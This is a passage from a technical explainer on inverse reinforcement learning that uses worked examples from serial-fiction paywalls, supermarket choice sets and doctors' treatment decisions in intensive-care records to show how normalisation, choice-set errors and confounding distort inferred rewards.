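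If the price accounts for 1 point of this cost, making the chapter free raises the share who go on from 60% to 80.3%. Suppose 80% of those who finish any later chapter pay for the next, so everyone who gets past this one buys four more on average. Out of 100 readers, the locked chapter leads to 60 × 5 = 300 purchases, and the free one to 80.3 × 4 ≈ 321. For a stronger chapter that 90% would pay for, the totals are 450 purchases if locked and 384 if free.

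Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations. Free access helped readers who were willing to pay get through weaker episodes, and they could then buy more. Revenue rose when the platform put its paywalls at the most engaging episodes and left the weaker ones free.

The example treats all readers alike, but those who continue only because a chapter is free may well buy less later. The model therefore gives each group of readers its own reward function, although the log does not record which group a reader belongs to. The documentation for econirl's *AIRL-Het*, a software version, describes the procedure. The software starts with a guess at each group's policy and calculates how probable each reader's record is under each policy. If two groups are equally large and a record is twice as probable under the first group's policy, that reader counts as two-thirds a member of the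 first group. The software then refits the rewards with these weights and repeats both steps until the results settle.

A single reward function for everyone might not describe anyone. econirl's *Content consumption with latent viewer types* simulates two types of viewer, and an average of the two would fit neither. One type puts a weight of 4 on enjoyment and 0.05 on getting tired of a category, so they keep watching the same thing. The other type has weights of 0.5 and 3, so they keep switching.

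### How much depends on the zero

van der Laan and colleagues consider it reasonable to give an outside option a reward of zero. But quitting a story means doing something else, and the value of that can vary. If another good series is free for one week, quitting is more attractive that week, and the model will wrongly conclude that readers disliked the chapters they reached then. Readers who quit one story may also start another on the same platform. A price rise on every series would then make quitting less attractive too, and a model that keeps its reward at zero would predict too many departures.

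Predicting the effect of a new price does not depend on the normalisation if the analyst knows how many points of reward the price is worth. But changing the waiting time alters where waiting leads, so the finding that delays make readers more likely to pay does depend on the normalisation.

Tests by econirl on simulated readers fit this distinction. In its *Serialized-Content Example*, each reader can pay and advance, wait for free, or leave for good. The simulation had two groups of readers and 61 states, and the method put 89.5% of readers in the right group. The testers then changed the environment and measured how much value a reader would lose by acting on the fitted reward instead of the true one. In the worse of the two groups, the loss was 0.007 when they removed an action, 0.015 when they changed a reward and 0.119 when they changed the dynamics. Quitting really was worth zero in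 this simulation, so the larger loss under changed dynamics came from estimation error, and a wrong normalisation would add to it.

Rawat and Rust also report that Lee and colleagues fitted a model to the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how behaviour changed in the treatment group. This is better evidence than a good fit to the log. But Rawat and Rust give no figures and do not say what the experiment changed. If it changed only prices, even a model with the wrong reward for quitting could have predicted the change accurately.

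### The same wants in two environments

An analyst can avoid assuming any particular reward by observing the same person under different dynamics. At the fork, call the rewards for turning left and right $l$ and $r$, and the rewards at the two destinations $a$ and $b$. The driver goes left 73% of the time when left leads to $a$, and right 73% of the time after someone swaps the destinations. With $\mu=1$, this gives two equations:

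$$(l+a)-(r+b)=1,\qquad (l+b)-(r+a)=-1.$$

Adding the two equations gives $l=r$, and subtracting them gives $a-b=1$. It takes both records to show that the driver wants the place and does not care about the turn.

Rawat and Rust report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved the general result that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues (2022) showed that a reward can carry over to a new environment even if it isn't fully determined, provided the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent. Some features of the reward may stay unknown without affecting what the person would do.

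But linear independence is not enough when data is limited. Suppose the second environment swaps the destinations on a random 1% of trips. The value gap between the two turns falls from 1 to 0.98, so the analyst must estimate how much the driver cares about the destinations from a difference of 0.02. An error of 0.1 in measuring that difference becomes an error of 5 in $a-b$. With a complete swap, the same measurement error would produce an error of only 0.05 in $a-b$.

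Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), make this precise by measuring the angles between the two environments' dynamics. Wide enough angles guarantee that the reward transfers to any dynamics. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward learned in a single environment transfers to small changes in that environment. In the example, an analyst who thinks the driver simply enjoys turning left would predict left turns on 73.1% of trips after the 1% swap, while the true figure would be 72.7%. A change this small reveals little about the reward, but predictions based on a wrong reward are also only slightly off.

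### Choosing, combining and translating environments

A researcher who can choose the environments can look for the most informative ones. The active method of Villin and colleagues first tries each available set of dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates which set would reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward that matter for transfer, and the expert acts under that set. After $n$ rounds, the bound on the transfer error is roughly proportional to $1/n$, regardless of how many sets are available. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst knows how noisy the expert's choices are.

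An analyst cannot use this procedure on a finished log, but calculating what each environment would reveal does not require controlling the environment. An analyst with records from before and after several past changes could use this calculation to decide which change to study.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, May 2026) describes a method that aims to find a good policy for a target environment using only a passive log of expert behaviour in a source environment. Estimating the reward from the source and then planning in the target as if that estimate were exact lets some errors in the estimate pass into the plan. The method instead solves both problems together, giving more weight to source errors that would matter in the target. This cancels the direct effect of errors in the reward estimate, although other sampling errors remain.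 Results from a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

The target data only have to show where actions lead, so they can come from anyone's behaviour, good or bad. But the source log must cover the situations and actions that the best policy in the target would produce. If high prices stopped nearly everyone at chapter 20, the log contains little about the later chapters that readers would reach under a cheaper scheme. The method also needs a normalisation, and if that is wrong, the full error carries over to the target.

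Sometimes the new environment contains objects that the log does not. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) handles these with a language model. For example, a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class. The language model compares this with other behaviour in the same scene and describes the likely intent, such as packing art supplies. If modelling clay appears later and the language model classifies it as serving the same purpose, the robot scores the clay as if it were a paintbrush, without changing the learned reward function.

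In four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT predicted people's preferences better than methods that matched objects by appearance or by wording. It also worked on a real robot arm. The comparison behaviour can come from a simple route planner, so an analyst with a passive log could supply it. But the log may fit several intents, which is a harder problem. Someone who has read six vampire romances may want vampires or romance, and the language model would choose between them by common sense, not by anything the reader did. The demonstrations in GIFT came from people who were trying to make their purpose clear, unlike the readers in a passive log.

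### Changes that nobody made for the analyst

People who keep passive logs cannot choose the environments, but prices change, roads close and governments reform policies during the recording. These natural experiments can help determine the reward only if they change where actions lead.

Researchers cannot use behaviour after a simple road closure or price change to distinguish between the reward functions that fit a log, because those functions all predict the same response. They can still use it to test the softmax assumption, and a price change can show how many points of reward a dollar is worth. A new one-way system is more informative because the same turn now leads to a different street.

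Waiting times are informative for the same reason. In *Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, a companion study that Lee also describes in *Selected Abstracts*, Lee, Kumar and Sudhir examined cuts of different sizes in the waiting times for 10,000 series on a US platform with over a million users. Shorter waits greatly increased reading. Moderate cuts could raise revenue, while drastic cuts could reduce paid reading, though less where chapters ended on strong cliffhangers. The study measured these effects without inferring a reward function, but records of this kind show people reading similar stories under several sets of dynamics.

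The timing of the change must also be unrelated to other things that affect behaviour. If a platform shortens the wait for series that are losing readers, a simple comparison will mix the effect of the shorter wait with the decline. To avoid this, Lee, Kumar and Sudhir matched similar series and compared how each changed over time. This works if the matched series would otherwise have followed the same trend.

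The people and their preferences must also stay the same. The shorter waits attracted new readers, so the population of readers changed. An analyst who pools readers from before and after the change could mistake a change in readership for evidence about what an individual reader wants. Following individuals who were present throughout avoids this, but the results then apply only to those readers.

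Observing the same people before and after a change is harder when they take part only once. Journal of Marketing's *The Question for Online Educational Platforms* describes a marketing course on Coursera with 32 short lectures and 4 quizzes, which over 67,000 people took. The platform switched from releasing the material weekly to releasing it all at once, without changing the content. This changed the dynamics, because finishing the first week's lectures now led straight to the second week's. But most people take an introductory course once, so the analyst has to assume that people who enrolled after the switch wanted the same things as those who enrolled before it.

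Finally, readers need to know the new rules and have had time to adjust. A reader who still believes that the next chapter unlocks in a week will act on the old dynamics, and an analyst who assumes the new dynamics will infer the wrong reward. Leaving out the first weeks after a change reduces this error, provided the log still covers enough behaviour after readers have adjusted.

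## A shopper who never noticed the cheaper packet

A reader who has not heard about a new waiting time is wrong about where an action leads. People can also be unaware that an action is available. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop that sells a cheap, plain packet of peanuts and a more expensive, flashy packet with fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. An observer who assumes that she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

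Suppose the observer initially thinks it equally likely that the plain packet is worth 2 points to the shopper and the flashy one 1, or the reverse. If she sees both packets, then under softmax choice with $\mu=1$ she buys the one she prefers 73% of the time. One purchase of the flashy packet therefore raises the observer's belief that she prefers it from 50% to 73%. Each further purchase multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so after five the observer is 99.3% sure. But if she sees only the flashy packet, she will buy it whichever she prefers, so any number of purchases should leave the belief at 50%.

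Real shoppers overlook a product on some trips and notice it on others. Say the shopper prefers the plain packet, always sees the flashy one, and sees the plain one on a share $q$ of her trips. She then buys the plain packet on $0.73q$ of her trips. If $q$ is below about 68%, most of her purchases are flashy, and a long enough record will convince the observer that she prefers flashy packets. Shoppers look more often at the centre of a display and at the middle shelves, as Kim, Baek and Lee (2026) note in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, so the observer could make this mistake when the plain packet is at the end of the bottom shelf.

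The mistake does little harm while the shelf stays the same, because she will keep buying the flashy packet. It matters when someone uses the inferred reward elsewhere. A shopping assistant that used it to order from a web page listing both packets would pick the one she likes less.

### What else could she have done?

Freedman and colleagues build on a framework called reward-rational implicit choice, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) set out in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. It treats every kind of informative behaviour as a roughly rational choice from a set of options. To use it, an analyst has to specify the choice set $C$ and a grounding function $\psi$, which translates each option into a rollout that a reward function can score. The probability of choosing option $c$ is then

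$$P(c\mid r,C)=\frac{\exp\{r(\psi(c))/\mu\}}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\{r(\psi(c'))/\mu\}}.$$

Someone who switches off a robot, for example, could have left it running. The grounding function maps "off" to the robot's movements so far followed by standing still, and "leave it on" to the rest of its planned route. Switching it off is then evidence that the person prefers the first outcome to the second. Similarly, an untrodden carpet next to a worn path suggests that people chose not to walk on the carpet, since they could have done so.

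The formula also shows why the choice set matters. The chosen option is in the numerator, and every option in $C$ is in the denominator. If $C$ has only one member, the fraction is 1 under any reward function, so the choice provides no information about the reward. When a person compares two robot movements on a screen, the analyst knows $C$. In most other cases the analyst has to assume it, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong assumption can make the inferred reward worse.

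IRL usually assumes that the person chose among all possible rollouts. Zhao and Liang describe how this affects research on route choice. Models that choose among whole routes need a list of alternatives, and their estimates can vary significantly with the list. Models that choose one road segment at a time need no list. However, the best-known of these, a close relative of maximum entropy IRL, is equivalent to a model that chooses from an unrestricted set of routes, so it treats a driver as having considered and rejected every back street in the city.

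### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues classify the possible errors by how the observer's assumed set overlaps with the person's real one, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person. They leave out cases where the person picks something the observer thought impossible, because the observer would then know the assumed set was wrong.

| Class | Options the observer assumes | Was the best option open to the person? | Observer's confidence | Mean regret |
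|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of the person's | Yes | Usually too high | 0.040 |
| A2 | All of the person's, and others | Yes | Usually too low | −0.040 |
| A3 | Some of the person's, and others | Yes | Usually too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | All of the person's, and others | No | Usually too low | 0.228 |
| B3 | Some of the person's, and others | No | No clear pattern | 2.059 |

Class B1 is empty because a person who could take every option the observer has in mind could also take the best one. A peanut shopper who would have preferred the plain packet belongs to B2. If she would have bought the flashy one anyway, her case belongs to A2, and the observer's conclusion is true but unjustified.

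The figures come from simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares. Some squares contained lava, one corner was the goal, and each step carried a penalty. A simulated person knew the true reward and showed the best route in her choice set. A simulated robot then inferred the weights on lava and time twice, once with her real choice set and once with a wrong one, and planned a route from each belief. Regret is the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong set, and is negative if the wrong set led to a better route. Freedman and colleagues drew six random pairs of sets for each class on each grid, for 24 trials per class.

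The median regret was zero in every class. The wrong set usually changed the robot's belief, but not enough to change its route. The high mean for B3 comes from a few trials with very high regret, up to 24.7, while no trial in A3 or B2 exceeded 1.7. The mean is imprecise with so few trials, but there is a clear reason for B3 to be the worst class.

Suppose the person can choose between only two routes, both poor, and shows the one that crosses slightly less lava. An observer whose set contains both routes and some better ones can still learn that she dislikes lava, but may wrongly conclude that she likes long trips. In B3, the observer's set can leave out the route she rejected. The route she showed may then be the longest in the set and cross the most lava, so the observer concludes that she wants long trips and lava, and its belief moves directly away from the truth.

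The peanut observer makes this extreme mistake even though the case is in B2. The shopper saw only one packet, so she rejected no worse option from which the observer could learn something true. This also makes the peanut observer too confident, whereas observers in B2 were usually not confident enough.

Freedman and colleagues also tested one realistic bias. People may take the word "goal" to mean the end of the trip, so the simulated person considered only routes that finished at the goal. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. That route was better, but the person didn't consider it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot's regret was 0.666, almost three times the mean for B2, although the person's and robot's sets of routes differed by only one route.

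### When the errors cancel

The regrets for A1 and A2 are exact opposites, and Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why. Suppose the person would make the same choice from either of two choice sets, $X$ and $Y$. If her real set is $X$ and the observer assumes $Y$, the regret is the reward from planning with $X$ minus the reward from planning with $Y$. Swapping the sets reverses the subtraction, so the regret changes sign. If both arrangements are equally likely, the average regret is therefore zero.

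Neither condition is likely to hold for attention. The two arrangements would be equally likely only if it were as common for an observer to miss a product the shopper considered as for a shopper to miss a product on the observer's list. An analyst with the shop's stock list has every product on it, so nearly all the errors are products the shopper missed. The other condition fails whenever a shopper misses the product she would have liked best, because she would have chosen it from the larger set. The zero is also an average over many cases, so it need not hold for a shopper who misses the same packet every week because it is always on the bottom shelf.

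Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers assume a large choice set when in doubt, since this makes the harmless class A2 more likely and the dangerous class B3 less likely. This is reasonable protection against the worst errors, but the peanut observer had already assumed the larger set. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that their randomly drawn sets are unrealistic and plan to study sets based on actual human biases.

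### Inferring attention from prices

Economists call the options a person actually evaluates her consideration set. They have studied these sets for decades, because a product that few people buy may be unpopular or merely unnoticed. One difficulty is that 20 products can form over a million different sets.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a way to estimate attention from purchases and prices alone, which they present in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?* (2021). In standard models where everyone considers everything, a \$1 rise in the price of A sends as many buyers to B as a \$1 rise in the price of B sends to A. Inattention can break this symmetry. Suppose people keep their current insurance plan without looking at others, unless a price rise prompts them to shop around. Let $w$ be the share who look at all the plans, $s_0$ and $p_0$ the current plan's market share and price,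 and $s_j$ and $p_j$ those of a rival. Then

$$\frac{\partial \ln w}{\partial p_0}=\frac{1}{s_j}\left(\frac{\partial s_j}{\partial p_0}-\frac{\partial s_0}{\partial p_j}\right).$$

Suppose a \$1 rise in the current plan's price adds 0.5 percentage points to the rival's share, but a \$1 rise in the rival's price adds only 0.3 points to the current plan's share. The extra 0.2 points come from people who have started looking. If the rival's share is 10%, the number of people looking has grown by 2%. To find what share of people are looking now, the analyst needs a price at which everyone looks, or a formula that links attention to price. If growth continues at 2% per dollar and everyone is looking after a \$50 rise, then $e^{-1}$, or 37%, are looking now.

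Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested the approach on 149 students, who each made 50 choices from random subsets of the same ten goods. More expensive goods appeared more often. Assuming that the students always saw all ten goods gives an estimate that a \$1 rise in price lowers a good's value by 0.054. Using the goods actually shown gives 0.173. The new model, which did not use that information, gave 0.157 or 0.196 depending on the fitting method. This is strong evidence that the method can work, though the computer picked the subsets by the same kind of rule that the model assumes.

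They then studied prescription drug insurance for elderly Americans, about 94% of whom kept the same plan from one year to the next. If enrollees had considered every plan, it would take a switching cost of \$1,224 to explain this. Allowing for inattention reduces the estimate to \$287 and implies that people consider about two plans a year, including their own.

The two estimates lead to opposite predictions about an untried policy of moving people to cheaper plans unless they object. If people paid full attention, they would switch back. With inattention, most would stay, and those who save at least \$300 would be considerably better off. Here nobody knows which plans people considered, so the prediction depends on the model's assumptions. For instance, the model assumes that a plan's features can affect attention to that plan but not to all its rivals, and that unrecorded causes of attention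 are unrelated to unrecorded causes of preference.

The method also works only if prices affect attention. If the shopper misses the plain packet because it looks dull, and would miss it at any price, the responses to price stay symmetric and can't be used to infer what she saw.

*Quantile restrictions, revealed rankings, and the limits of multinomial choice* (2026) describes a different approach that suits that case. In its two-option model, some people consider only one option, for reasons unrelated to its value or price. If the plain packet became so cheap that everyone who saw both would buy it, and 30% of shoppers still bought the flashy one, those shoppers must have seen only the flashy one. The approach requires extreme prices, and a price that low might itself draw attention to the plain packet.

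### Using past purchases, or settling for a range

Analysts with records of repeated choices sometimes treat everything a person has bought before as her choice set. Guevara (2026) proves in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* that the resulting estimates converge to the true values as the number of people and the number of past choices per person grow. Simulations suggest that about five past choices per person may be enough. But the person's real choice set, her tastes and the products' attributes must stay the same, and the method failed in simulations where attributes varied. It therefore suits a shop with stable prices, unlike Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's method, which needs prices to change.

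For a shopper who has bought five flashy packets and nothing else, Guevara's set contains only the flashy packet, so her purchases carry no information about her tastes. This is correct if she never saw the plain packet. If she saw it every time and disliked it, the method discards evidence of her tastes.

An analyst unwilling to make any of these assumptions can report a range. Suppose the shopper always sees the flashy packet and buys the plain one on 30% of trips. She may have seen both packets on every trip, or she may have seen the plain one only on the trips when she bought it. Her chance of choosing the plain packet when she sees both is therefore between 30% and 100%. If the analyst learns that the shopper saw both on at least 60% of trips, the range narrows to between 30% and 50%.

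*Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) extends this idea to data that record which products people inspected as well as which they chose. It characterises every combination of search and choice that could be optimal given some information the person might have had. An analyst can then keep all the parameter values consistent with the data without assuming what people knew before they searched.

### Recording what people saw

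A record of the available options narrows the choice set directly. For a physical shop, this includes stock levels, because a product may have sold out. Studies of sold-out products typically use each store's sales and inventory data (*Demand Analysis under Price Rigidity and Endogenous Assortment*, 2025). Online shops can save the whole page of results. *Contextual Visual Distinctiveness in Online Product Search* (2026) uses a log of 56,931 searches that each led to one click, with about 18 products per search. The study dropped a whole search if even one product's record failed the quality checks, because the remaining products would no longer represent the choice the person faced. But a list of the products on a page does not show how far down the person scrolled.

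People's reports of what they noticed are unreliable. *Does In-Store Marketing Work?* (Chandon, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2008) compared eye-tracking recordings of shoppers with what the shoppers remembered looking at. Their memories matched their choices so closely that recall measured what they thought of a brand better than it measured where they had looked.

Eye tracking is more direct. *STARE* (2025) predicts choices from the eye movements of 163 people looking at digital supermarket shelves with 244 products. According to the review *The Application of Biometric Approaches in Agri-Food Marketing*, Reutskaja and colleagues (2011) found that shoppers under time pressure chose well among the items they had seen, which supports treating the products people look at as their choice set.

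But gaze only approximates the choice set. In *Visual attention towards food during unplanned purchases*, a pilot study with mobile eye trackers, shoppers looked directly at the product they bought in 81 of 88 spontaneous purchases. In the other seven, a choice set based on recorded gaze would leave out the product they chose. Shoppers also consider brands from memory before they see the shelf.

Preference affects gaze too. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) reports that people look towards the image they will choose about a second before they respond. An analyst who counts only products with long looks would therefore tend to leave out products the person saw and rejected, which are the most informative. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recommend treating gaze as something that makes attention more likely, rather than as a measure of it.

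Someone who controls the display can instead show each product in every position, to separate the product's appeal from the advantage of its position. Kim and colleagues did this with AI shoppers, models that choose from pictures of shelves. One model picked the product labelled A 45.3% of the time even when grey paint hid the products. A correction for labels and positions reduced this to 13.9%, close to the 9.0% expected if the model picked every product equally often. The AI shoppers favoured the top of the picture several times more strongly than people do, so they are a poor substitute for data on what people notice.

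### Inferring the choice set and the reward together

An observer can also treat the choice set as a second unknown. Suppose the peanut observer thinks the shopper is equally likely to see both packets on every trip or only the flashy one. After the first flashy purchase, the observer is 58% sure, rather than 73%, that she prefers flashy packets. After five, the observer is only 55% sure of that, but 90% sure that she has never seen the plain packet, because even a shopper who preferred the flashy one would probably have bought the plain one by then if she had seen both.

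This works only because the observer knows that the two values differ by exactly 1 point. If she might prefer the flashy packet by 5 points, that preference would explain five purchases of it in a row about as well as her not noticing the plain packet would. The observer cannot tell which explanation is right from her purchases if the shelf stays the same.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) reports some success with a related problem. In its simulation, two people had the same reward function but different beliefs about their environment, and the method recovered that reward function from either person's choices. But each choice was between two partial rollouts shown to the person, so the choice set was known.

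To separate attention from preference, the observer needs something that changes what the shopper notices without changing what she likes. Giving the plain packet more space is better than moving it to a higher shelf, which could change how she judges it because shoppers believe retailers put the best products at the top. Chandon and colleagues found that extra facings, meaning more packets side by side at the front of the shelf, improved people's evaluation of a brand only by attracting attention.

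Suppose the shop gives the plain packet more shelf space, so that the shopper notices it on 76% of her trips instead of 60%, and she still always sees the flashy packet. If she prefers the plain packet, its share of her purchases rises by 11.7 points, from 43.9% to 55.6%. If she prefers the flashy one, the plain packet's share rises by 4.3 points. Dividing the rise in purchases by the 16-point rise in noticing gives the probability that she picks the plain packet when she sees both, which is 73% in the first case and 27% in the second.

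## Doctors' treatment choices in hospital records

A doctor chooses between treatments with uncertain effects, whereas the peanut shopper knew roughly what she would get from either packet. The hospital record shows only how the patient fared under the treatment given. To infer the doctor's priorities, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened under the other treatments. We assume for now that the record includes everything that influenced the choice.

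### When treated patients die more often

Say doctors treat 80 of 100 severely ill patients and 20 of 100 mildly ill ones, with these results:

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |

Treatment lowers mortality in both severity groups, yet treated patients die almost twice as often as untreated patients because most of them were already severely ill. Severity is a confounder, but it is recorded, so the analyst can adjust for it. The rates in the table imply that 22.5% of the 200 patients would die if doctors treated all of them, and 30% would die if doctors treated none.

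An observer who uses the raw figures thinks that treatment causes 15 extra deaths per 100 patients. Since doctors treat half of all patients, a softmax choice model implies that they find treating and not treating equally attractive overall. The observer therefore concludes that doctors see some other benefit in treatment and accept the extra deaths to get it.

The rates within each group lead to a more sensible conclusion. Treatment prevents 10 deaths per 100 severe patients, and doctors choose it for 80% of them. It prevents 5 deaths per 100 mild patients, and doctors choose it for 20% of them. Under a softmax choice model, these rates are consistent with doctors who want to prevent deaths but consider the burden of treatment as bad as 7.5 deaths per 100 patients.

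Importance weighting gives the same adjusted rates. Each treated severe patient gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each treated mild patient a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The 33 deaths among these patients then count as 45 out of 200, or 22.5%.

Adjustment is harder over a hospital stay, because a patient's condition on Tuesday affects Tuesday's treatment but is also partly a result of Monday's treatment. An analyst who ignores Tuesday's condition makes the same mistake as the observer above, but comparing only patients in the same condition on Tuesday leaves out any improvement in that condition that Monday's treatment caused.

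### From predicted outcomes to priorities

Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-If" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, introduced counterfactual IRL, which describes a doctor's priorities as weights on the predicted effects of treatment. In their main example, a doctor decides repeatedly whether to give a cancer patient a drug that shrinks the tumour but has side effects. The method has four parts:

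1. **Predict the outcome of each treatment.** A neural network reads the patient's history $h$ and predicts the next tumour volume $U$ and level of side effects $Z$ under each possible action $a$. To reduce confounding, training makes the network summarise each history in a form that does not reveal which treatment the doctor chose.
2. **Write the reward as a weighted sum of the predictions,** $R(h,a)=w_U\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid h,a]+w_Z\,\mathbb{E}[Z\mid h,a]$. Both weights should be negative. A doctor with a larger weight on tumour volume treats more aggressively.
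3. **Estimate what other policies would produce.** A second network estimates the total tumour volume and side effects that a patient would go on to have under a given policy, with later values discounted.
4. **Match the doctors' totals.** The algorithm sets the weights to the difference between the doctors' totals and those of a trial policy, finds the best policy for these weights, and repeats. It returns the weights whose policy came closest to the doctors' totals.

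Suppose the doctors' patients have average totals of 3 for tumour volume and 2 for side effects, while the first trial policy produces 5 and 1. Subtracting the policy's totals from the doctors' gives weights of −2 and +1, which wrongly implies that doctors favour side effects. The best policy for these weights treats very aggressively and produces totals of 1 and 6. The algorithm then finds the mixture of the two policies closest to the doctors' totals, which produces about 3.7 and 2.6. Subtracting again gives weights of about −0.7 and −0.6, so both are now correctly negative, with slightly more weight on tumour volume.

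Part 3 is difficult because a trial policy may put patients in situations that the doctors' policy rarely produced. Simulating whole stays with a learned model lets prediction errors build up. An earlier method, deep successor feature networks, avoids simulation but is reliable only for policies close to the doctors' own, so it needs a good starting policy. Counterfactual IRL starts from recorded histories and extends each by a single predicted step:

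$$\mu^{\pi}(h,a)=\phi(h,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mu^{\pi}(h',a')\big].$$

Here $\phi(h,a)$ is the predicted outcome, $h'$ is the history with that action and outcome added, and $\mu^{\pi}$ is the discounted total under policy $\pi$. During training, the algorithm can test any action after any recorded history, so the policy it evaluates need not resemble the doctors'.

The estimate still depends on extrapolation when doctors rarely chose an action for similar patients. The method also uses the average predicted outcome as the starting point for the next step. If a drug eliminates the tumour in half of patients and leaves it at 20 units in the other half, the next step starts from a tumour of 10 units, which no patient would have.

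### Simulated tumours and real antibiotics

Bica and colleagues first tested the method on simulated doctors, whose true weights they knew. They generated 10,000 patient histories of up to 20 steps, in which the effects of treatment depended on the previous five steps. One simulated doctor put a weight of −0.3 on tumour volume and −0.7 on side effects. Over 10 runs, counterfactual IRL consistently gave side effects the heavier weight. A version with an ordinary prediction model also ranked the two correctly, but its weights varied much more between runs. A version that used only the patient's current condition failed to recover the weights.

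They then studied 6,631 intensive-care patients who had received antibiotics, using MIMIC-III, a public database of records from a Boston hospital. The table shows how often each method's policy chose the same action as the doctor:

| Method | Simulated doctor | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual IRL | 81.8% | 83.4% |
| Ordinary prediction model, full history | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| Successor features, full history | 76.3% | 75.3% |
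| Successor features, current condition | 75.4% | 73.5% |
| Ordinary prediction model, current condition | 62.5% | 70.1% |

The first two methods differ mainly in how they handle confounding, which seems to account for a difference of 4 to 6 percentage points. In the simulation, Bica and colleagues could also measure how well each policy served the simulated doctor's goals. Counterfactual IRL did best in all six combinations of weights and discount factor, though it sometimes fell well short of the doctor's own policy.

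For the real doctors, body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. Bica and colleagues note that this agrees with medical guidelines, since both are signs of a possible serious infection. But a sign that prompts treatment is not necessarily what the doctor wants to change. Doctors give antibiotics to a feverish patient because the fever suggests an infection. Paracetamol also lowers a fever, so a planner that used these weights and had paracetamol as an option might prescribe it instead of the antibiotic. While antibiotics are the only option, the goal of lowering the fever and the goal of treating the infection can fit the record equally well.

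### Curves in place of weights

Most vital signs are healthiest in the middle of their range, but a single weight can only reward either higher values or lower ones. *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) replaces the weights with a generalised additive model, which gives each measurement its own curve and adds up the results. A doctor can see from the blood pressure curve which values the model rewards.

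Their method, CAIRL, adapts AIRL, the adversarial method described earlier in connection with readers of serial fiction. A model predicts the outcomes of the treatments the policy proposes, and the reward scores the patient's next condition. To correct for confounding, the prediction model gives more weight to records in which the doctor made an unusual choice. CAIRL also predicts only one step beyond a recorded history, and uses the recorded outcome whenever the policy picks the same treatment as the doctor.

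Chang and colleagues tested CAIRL on a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the true reward consisted of curves, the simulated expert scored −0.88, CAIRL −0.89 and counterfactual IRL −7.64. When the true reward was a weighted sum, the expert scored 1.71, CAIRL 1.68 and counterfactual IRL 1.63. CAIRL had access to the simulator's true transition dynamics, so the test shows the benefit of using curves in the reward but doesn't show whether CAIRL can correct for confounding.

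They also applied CAIRL to 9,404 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III involving hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. Every two hours, doctors chose levels of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. CAIRL's policy matched 74.7% of their choices. The curve for mean arterial pressure rose above 65 and fell after 100, in line with a reward clinicians designed for an earlier study. The curve for lactate, a sign of poor circulation, dropped sharply above 2, also as expected.

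A version with weights instead of curves matched the doctors' choices about equally often, but it rewarded high lactate. Models with similar accuracy can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about what doctors want. This is partly because CAIRL begins by keeping its policy close to a behaviour clone of the doctors, so the policy can match their choices whatever reward it learns. Without this step, CAIRL's accuracy fell to 12.9%.

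The curves also had implausible parts, such as a high reward for a systolic blood pressure of 200. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the type of model, which tends to stay flat at the extremes. Few patients treated for low blood pressure have a reading of 200, so the record contains little data to correct the curve there. A planner that used this reward for patients with high blood pressure would produce poor treatment plans.

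### Three assumptions and hospital practice

Both methods rely on three standard assumptions for estimating treatment effects from records. The first is that the record contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Intensive-care records contain many measurements, but they may omit things a doctor sees, such as whether a patient looks frightened or grey.

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) examined how far the recorded information explains doctors' choice of fluids, vasopressors, both or neither for hypotension. Ordinary IRL matched 55% of choices when given only the time, and 63% when also given 14 clinical variables. Benac and colleagues then adjusted each patient's reward just enough to make the doctor's choices look close to optimal. This raised the match to 89%, and the adjustments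 were less than half as large with the clinical variables as without them.

The unexplained choices may reflect information missing from the record or inconsistency among doctors. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors' choices were nearly optimal, so they interpret the adjustments as a measure of missing information. Adjustments fitted separately to each patient would also fit arbitrary differences between doctors, so the closer match alone does not support that interpretation.

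The second assumption, overlap, is that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving every treatment. Bica and colleagues note that this holds if doctors' choices are partly random, but guidelines can remove that randomness. Suppose a guideline requires doctors to treat all severe patients in the opening example. The record then contains no untreated severe patients, so mortality among severe patients without treatment could be anything from 0% to 100%. Overall mortality if nobody were treated could be anywhere from 5% to 55%, so the analyst cannot tell whether the treatment saves lives.

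When a guideline requires a doctor to treat, her decision also doesn't reveal her priorities, because she has only one option. If the analyst assumes that she could have chosen not to treat, inverse reinforcement learning will infer a strong preference for treatment from her compliance.

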